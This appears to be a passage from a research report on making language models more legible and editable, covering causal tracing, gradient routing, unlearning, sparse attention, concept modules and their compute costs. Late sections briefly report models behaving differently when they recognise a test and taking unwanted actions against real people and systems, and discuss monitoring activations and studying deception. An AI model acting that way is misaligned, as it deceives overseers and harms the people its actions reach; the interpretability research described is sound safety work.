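Even a large difference in editing success would be weak evidence about where a model stores its facts. Hase and colleagues showed this using causal tracing, a method for locating facts that works in three steps:

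1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the encoding of "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability rises to 0.462, those activations have recovered half of what the noise destroyed.

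On average, this method points to fairly early layers, where the editing method ROME makes its changes. But the layers vary widely from fact to fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and many of them seemed to be in other layers. If location matters, ROME should work best when it edits each fact in the layers where tracing finds it.

It didn't. At the layer ROME normally edits, success was slightly lower for facts that tracing found there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict from each piece of information:

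| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| How strongly tracing pointed to that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The first figure needs careful interpretation because average rewrite scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation in scores probably comes from edits failing at that layer. But tracing also poorly predicted paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, and the result held for another model, another set of facts and another method of locating facts.

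Hase and colleagues then tried to make editing more like tracing. They erased the correct answer, strengthened it, or forced the model to give it despite a noisy prompt, instead of inserting a new answer. Across four editing methods, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. The link was clearest when they forced answers from noisy prompts, which is the kind of edit most similar to tracing but also the least useful.

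They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others, because a transformer builds up its answer over many layers. In their view, tracing shows which activations carry a fact, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer. An edit that works therefore doesn't prove that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

This is limited evidence against training for localization, because Hase and colleagues studied ordinary models, located facts only to within a few layers, and mostly measured whether the answer changed. They didn't test whether further training could recover an erased fact. Localization could still make recovery harder if training had put all the relevant knowledge in a known place from the start.

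### Making edits part of training

Developers can also train a model to be easy to edit without controlling where it stores facts. Sinitsin and colleagues proposed one such method in *Editable Neural Networks* (2020). During training, the method makes trial edits using a few steps of gradient descent, then penalizes the model if an edit fails or changes unrelated predictions.

The objective is similar to MEND's, but it trains the model itself instead of a separate editor. The trial edits require extra compute throughout training. The objective doesn't reward the model for keeping a fact in one place or for having readable neurons, so a model could become easy to edit without becoming any easier to interpret.

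### Choosing where a model learns something

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control location directly. They label some of the training data and let it update only a chosen part of the network. In its simplest form, the rule for each weight is:

change in weight = −η × m × gradient

The mask m is 1 if this kind of data may train this weight and 0 otherwise. The whole network still contributes to each prediction.

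In one experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model and sent what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The output directions for "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words also lined up with that dimension, although the researchers hadn't labelled those words. Adding a number to the dimension made the model write about California. The researchers didn't have to search for this localized representation because they had chosen where to put it.

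This spread to related material is called absorption. Once the chosen part has learned something useful, it also reduces the model's errors on similar unlabelled text, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn from that text.

Gradient routing can remove knowledge from a model by adding neurons, confining what the model learns from unwanted material to them, and deleting them after training. Researchers tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the target. When some of these stories were unlabelled, routing removed more knowledge than filtering out the labelled ones and retraining from scratch, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. When every story was labelled, filtering was best at preventing relearning. In that case, routing did no better than RMU, a method that disrupts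 a finished model's representations of a topic, once the researchers accounted for the general damage routing had caused. Performance on the other stories fell in proportion to the amount of data routed.

The results were rougher in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons:

| Text | Increase in loss after deletion | Increase after repair and relearning |
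|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Deleting the neurons initially harmed the model's performance on ordinary text more than on virology. The researchers repaired most of the damage with a short round of training on web text, then let the model relearn from two virology documents. After this, virology was worse affected than ordinary text, even when they excluded the 20 routed words from the score. This shows that the neurons held more than those words, but the difference was only 0.18, so the removal was far from complete.

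### Cleaner removal of a whole subject

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed the method. The original version blocks gradients as they pass back through activations, which distorts the updates to earlier layers and still lets some shared weights learn from the unwanted data. The newer version, selective gradient masking, computes all the gradients normally and then discards the ones that the unwanted data produces for shared weights. It also switches off the reserved part on some of the other text, so that the model learns to work without it.

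Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. After they deleted those heads and neurons, the model predicted biology articles about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute.

To see how deep the removal went, they retrained several models on a mixture of biology and other text until each matched an ordinary model on biology:

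| How the researchers removed biology | Training steps needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

By this measure, deleting the reserved part was as thorough as never training the model on the subject. The model was slightly weaker overall, which could have slowed its relearning, but it still took about as long to recover as models of equal general ability trained without biology articles.

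On general topics, the model performed as if it had lost 5% or 6% of its training compute. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the loss was equivalent to 38%, because these subjects overlap with biology. Even before anything was deleted, the method left the model only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. A looser version of the method raised this to 70% but removed the biology knowledge less completely. A developer who wants to offer the model both with and without biology knowledge therefore has to trade performance in the first version against complete removal in the second.

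Because of absorption, the method can still work when some labels are missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model retained only as much Spanish from those tokens as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest of these models is very small.

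### Reserved neurons for memorized text

A model can also memorize a passage that appears many times in its training data. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that masking gradients to confine this memorization to reserved neurons works poorly. The shared neurons did not learn useful general patterns from the repeated text, and they came to depend on the reserved neurons, so deleting those made the whole model perform worse.

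Their alternative lets the shared neurons learn from all the text. Each passage has an identifier that switches on a fixed set of reserved neurons and leaves the rest off. The shared neurons partly forget the passage as they learn from other text. The passage's reserved neurons are active less often, so they forget less and gradually come to store the memorized details. This localizes the information because the same passage always gets the same neurons, whereas switching off neurons at random encourages the network to store redundant copies.

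In a test with 100 stories repeated 128 times, ordinary training brought the loss on those stories close to zero. With the new method, deleting the reserved neurons raised that loss to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had never memorized them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deletion closed at least half the gap between repeated and unseen stories. Performance on new text was about the same as after ordinary training. The researchers didn't test relearning and left open whether someone could still extract the stories.

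Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended the idea to individual sources. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and gave each of about 6 million articles its own selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer. To make the model forget an article, they switched it to the selection for the most similar article. The model then lost most facts that appeared only in the forgotten article but kept facts that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without the article. Two methods for unlearning after training damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

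In a separate test, the researchers removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from models. After unlearning with a gradient method, fewer than ten steps of retraining restored the knowledge, but the new design resisted the same retraining. It also matched an ordinary transformer on standard language tests.

These models can forget one article precisely, but that doesn't make their neurons easy to interpret. Each of the 6 million articles is assigned 100 of the 8,000 reserved neurons, so each neuron is shared by about 75,000 articles. Because the assignment is pseudo-random, those articles have no common theme. We therefore know which combination of neurons is reserved for an article, but each neuron may mean very little individually.

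Sharing neurons between articles also limits permanent deletion. Withholding an article's selection of neurons leaves its information in the weights. Setting the article's 100 neurons to zero removes 1.25% of the pool it shares with other articles. Doing this for 100 articles would remove about 72% of the pool.

### Switching subjects on and off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a method called GRAM. GRAM adds a small module to every MLP for each sensitive subject. Text on that subject always trains the module but only sometimes trains the shared weights. During training on general text, GRAM occasionally switches on a random module so that the model performs well with or without it.

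The first test of GRAM used children's stories, with four of 48 topics as the removable subjects. Each score below is the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss, so 1 means equal to the finished ordinary model. MaxEnt is an unlearning method applied after training.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
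| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, probably because predicting a story depends mostly on ordinary language. GRAM came close to the filtered models with one training run instead of five. Brief retraining almost completely reversed the effect of MaxEnt.

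The researchers then used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the removable subjects, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. On removed subjects, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, but Roland and colleagues note that the larger models still did better than smaller ones.

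A simpler method, LoRA, did almost as well. It trains a small set of extra weights for each subject on top of a frozen model that has never seen the sensitive data. GRAM did better when several modules were on at once, and its advantage was larger when half the training data had no labels. In that test, removed subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either LoRA or filtering. Roland and colleagues don't yet know how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models.

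### General regularizers and targeted methods

Dropout, weight decay and sparsity penalties act on everything a model learns, so nobody has to decide in advance what might need editing. But researchers still have to find each fact after training, and it may be spread over many neurons. There is also little direct evidence that general regularizers affect editing. The main evidence is the small MEND result, which favours leaving dropout out. Weight-sparse training might have a larger effect, but studies of it measured circuits and individual weights, not how well edits to facts worked.

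Targeted methods have produced much larger effects, particularly on relearning. They achieve this by fixing where the model will store the targeted material before it learns anything, so developers don't have to search for it later. However, developers need at least some labelled examples of what they may later want to remove, such as papers on virology, so they can't target a harmful tendency that nobody has noticed.

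The labels can be sparse, at least in simple settings. Cloud and colleagues trained a program to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost in a small grid, but only sometimes recorded which one it had reached. They routed the labeled cases to two separate modules, one for the diamond and one for the ghost, and then used only the diamond module. With labels 5% of the time, this method did about as well as others that had six times as many labels.

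The part of a network reserved for biology may still be as hard to interpret as any other group of neurons. Reserving it also does little to help a developer correct one biological fact without deleting the whole subject.

The two approaches can work together. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the second. They also added an L1 penalty on the numbers to help the halves specialize by discouraging each from carrying information it didn't need. A separate decoder given only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

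## What would it cost a laboratory to train a more legible model?

A laboratory can train a legible model with its usual amount of compute and accept worse performance, or spend more compute until the model performs as well as an ordinary one. The lost performance and the extra compute are two measures of the same shortfall. If the finished model also needs more computation for every token, the laboratory uses extra compute each time someone uses the model. In an ordinary transformer, processing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it saw in training, serving it has used about as much compute as training it.

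Some choices that might help legibility add no cost. Leaving out dropout, for example, improves performance when a model sees its training text only once. Weight-sparse training, by contrast, is very expensive.

### A dense run of 10²³ operations

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Suppose a dense model takes 10²³ operations to train. An H100, an Nvidia chip, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense matrices. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 of these chips would train the model in about three days.

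| | Dense model | Sparse model, 100 times | Sparse model, 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations to reach the same capability | 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Training time on 1,000 chips | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| Chips needed to serve the same users, if the dense model needs 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Dense training run of equal capability, if the budget stays at 10²³ | 10²³ | 10²¹ | 10²⁰ |

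The estimate comes from small research models, so the factor could be different in a run this large.

### Why zeros are expensive

A network in which 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero needs few useful multiplications, but a modern chip can't easily skip the rest. Its fastest circuits, called Tensor Cores on Nvidia's chips, work on large rectangular blocks of numbers. When the nonzero weights are scattered, almost every block contains a few of them, so the chip has to load and multiply the whole block.

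The chip's general-purpose circuits can skip the zeros, but on an H100 they perform only about 60 trillion operations per second. Based on arithmetic speed alone, they should be faster than the specialized matrix circuits whenever fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time. Nvidia's chips also support a compromise that requires at least two zeros in every group of four weights, but it can at most double the speed.

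New hardware would not fully solve the problem. A chip that can send any weight to any arithmetic unit needs space for the extra wiring, which leaves less space for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore think that networks with scattered zeros can never be as efficient as dense ones.

Skipping the zeros can also save only part of the work of training. Each step involves three large matrix multiplications per layer. One computes the layer's output, one passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and one calculates how each weight should change. The first two use the sparse weights and could skip the zeros. The third multiplies two dense matrices and has to include the zeroed weights, because its results determine which of them become nonzero again. In a dense network the three take about equal work, so even if the first two took no time, training would be only about three times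 as fast.

The Adam optimizer also keeps two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. A matrix with a billion entries therefore needs two billion averages, even if only a million of its entries are nonzero. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most important averages, the models trained noticeably worse.

Because the models start out dense and become sparse gradually over the first half of training, about 25% of their weights are nonzero on average over the whole run. Even on ideal hardware that skipped every zero weight, training would take a quarter as much compute as for a dense network of the same width, rather than a thousandth. The largest and sparsest models took 80% of training to reach their final sparsity, which raises the average to 40%. Some much faster schedules reached a similar final loss, so this extra compute may be avoidable.

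Finally, many neurons die during training. The laboratory still pays to compute them, but they add nothing to the model's ability. Gao and colleagues suggest better ways to restart them and to search for useful connections.

The researchers don't say how much each cause contributes to the total. Part of it comes from their decision not to rebuild their training system around the faster code they wrote for sparse matrices, because they wanted to be able to change their experiments quickly. A finished model has no gradients, optimizer averages or dense starting phase, so it should be easier to reduce the compute needed to run it than the compute needed to train it. One idea is to combine weight sparsity with a mixture-of-experts design, which saves compute by skipping whole experts instead of scattered weights.

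### Smaller models and narrower questions

Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way or to explain one completely. They hope instead to build research models at the level of GPT-3. Nobody would have to deploy these, so the third cost would mostly disappear, but the extra training compute might not. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and 100 times that is already 3 × 10²⁵. The real figure should be lower, because developers can now match GPT-3 with much less compute.

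Gao and colleagues also propose bridged sparse models for narrow behaviours such as deception. They think these models could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. But the laboratory has to choose the prompts in advance, and an explanation of deception on those prompts may not cover deception in situations nobody thought to include.

### Sparsifying attention after training

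A laboratory can also start from a finished model and change only part of it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this with attention. In ordinary attention, every earlier token gets a positive weight, so even a weight of 0.001 lets some information through. Draye and colleagues added a gate to each pair of tokens that is either open or closed:

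probability that the gate is open = 1 / (1 + e^(−query · key))

A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. The weight matrices stay dense, so the method avoids the hardware problem above.

With this method, the developer chooses the highest acceptable loss, and training closes as many gates as it can without exceeding it. The pressure to close gates rises when the loss is below this limit and falls when it is above. Most of the penalties in earlier sections instead require the developer to choose a strength and then see how much performance suffers.

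| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training passages | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, and the OLMo model largely kept its scores on standard tests. Loss still increased in both models, although Draye and colleagues describe the original loss as retained. By the rough conversion from the SoLU experiments, the increases are like losing about a tenth of GPT-2's parameters and a fifth of OLMo's.

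In return, circuits became smaller. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, 61 attention heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer before the sparsity penalty was applied, and 9 did afterwards. Across the other tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Part of the drop in connections is expected, because the sparse models have hundreds of times fewer connections to begin with. The drop in heads is better evidence, since the penalty applies to connections, not heads.

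The researchers tried ablating the other parts with zeros and with averages, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. As in Drori's replication, this choice may have made the circuits less faithful.

The method also saved researchers time. Draye and colleagues used transcoders to trace how features in GPT-2 influence each other. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", more than forty attention heads in the original model carried most of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with five in the sparse model. Computing a map of these influences took minutes instead of hours, because a closed gate can't carry influence and doesn't need to be tested.

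*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021), an older study of models that classify text, is less encouraging. It found no reliable way to use sparse attention to identify a small set of important input words. By the time a later layer attends to a position, that position may already hold information from many words, so knowing that a head reads from one position doesn't reveal which words influenced it. Draye and colleagues were tracing circuits rather than ranking words, so the two results are compatible. But both concern only how information moves between tokens, and sparse attention leaves the MLPs as they were.

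### Named concepts in a commercial model

The company Guide Labs sees interpretability as something to build into a product. Its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that took 7.6 × 10²² operations to train, close to the total for the dense run in the example above.

Steerling has an extra module between its last transformer layer and its output. The module rebuilds the layer's result from a list of directions, so the score for each possible token is an exact sum:

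score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Guide Labs extracted more than 33,000 named concepts from millions of documents and trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. When someone asked Steerling whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of its answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining Steerling.

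The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Adding 4% to a training run of 10²³ operations would mean 4 × 10²¹ extra operations, whereas training a weight-sparse model would take at least 10²⁵ in total. With the same list of concepts, the module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters, though a more capable model might need a longer list. The calculation also leaves out the work of labelling the text.

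It is harder to tell how much the module reduces performance. Steerling scored within about 10% of the average of similarly sized open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That gap probably comes partly from the difference in compute and partly from the module, but the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the module and concluded that interpretability imposes a small, fixed offset instead of a growing penalty. But this offset is in the scaling exponents, which describe how quickly loss falls as compute grows, and not in the loss itself. The best loss was proportional to compute^(−0.060) for ordinary autoregressive models, which predict one token at a time, and to compute^(−0.070) for models with the module. Taken literally, these exponents mean the interpretable models would eventually overtake the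 ordinary ones. More likely, as Guide Labs explains, the module takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models and makes them unusually bad, which exaggerates the improvement with size. The results are encouraging for larger models, but they don't show how the module affects loss at 8 billion parameters.

The concepts also explain less than the exact sum suggests. Named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to Steerling's scores, but this figure doesn't separate out the named ones. A language model rated the match between the named concepts and the words they promote at 3.77 out of 5 on average. And because the module takes its input from an ordinary transformer, it can show that "Risk and Danger" contributed to an answer, but not how the earlier layers computed that the concept applied.

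The cheaper methods generally make a smaller part of the model's computation legible:

| Method | Measured cost | What becomes easier to examine | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, in training and in use | Individual connections throughout the model | 1.9 billion weights, nearly all zero |
| Sparse attention after training | Loss higher by 0.02 to 0.04 | Which heads move information between tokens | 7 billion parameters |
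| Concept module | 4% of parameters; performance cost unclear | The last step before the output | 8 billion parameters |
| L1 penalty on neuron activity | Accuracy lower by at most 0.3 points; 17% to 21% faster in use | Possibly neurons, but nobody has tested this | 2 billion parameters |

The last row, from the work by Cetin and colleagues described earlier, shows that legibility and speed need not conflict. Their models' activations contain zeros, and the researchers designed the software to exploit those zeros.

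### What laboratories say they want

In November 2025, OpenAI called its work on sparse models "a very ambitious bet" and a complement to studying dense ones. It described two ways around the inefficiency: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability. It acknowledged that reading a model's written reasoning had so far been more immediately useful than reverse-engineering its internals, but warned that reading the reasoning might stop working.

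The following month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by results. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless in a case study of models that behave differently when they recognize a test. He said the team succeeded by subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another.

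Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now concentrates more on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalize. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitoring them requires examining their activations directly. Another is that models have taken unwanted actions against real people and computer systems, and these actions need to be explained.

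None of these statements rejects training for legibility, but the work that Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe has to deal with the models they already have.

### Paying for legibility or for better tools

One argument for better tools is that investigators may need to examine a model that is already deployed. If that model attacked a real computer system, studying a more legible one trained later wouldn't show them what happened. Tools for ordinary models are also already producing useful results. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, and examining ordinary neurons helped show how the methods hid it.

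A legible model only as capable as GPT-3 might not do the things that most worry safety researchers. Nanda says, for example, that researchers could not study how models respond to being tested until much more capable models existed. This is a serious problem for the plan to learn from small sparse models, but it matters less for finding basic patterns, such as how models copy names or keep track of brackets.

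Training a more legible model may be worth some cost because better tools may not be enough. Guide Labs argues that tools applied after training, such as the linear probes described earlier, explain a model that was not trained to make their explanations valid. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this argument, but the problem is real, and it becomes more important as models' written reasoning reveals less.

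Tools for interpreting ordinary models can also be expensive. Draye and colleagues could not afford to train transcoders for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, so they traced features only in GPT-2. If a more legible model performs slightly worse but makes every later investigation faster, the time saved could make up for the loss at a laboratory that investigates its models often.

The compute penalty is a strong argument against weight-sparse training at the frontier, but it carries little weight against methods that raise loss by only 1% or 2%. A laboratory could keep its original model for users and sparsify the attention of a copy for its researchers. The product would be no worse, but the researchers would have to show that what they found in the copy was also true of the original. Draye and colleagues trained their sparse models to imitate the original's predictions, which keeps the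 outputs similar but doesn't guarantee that both models compute them in the same way.
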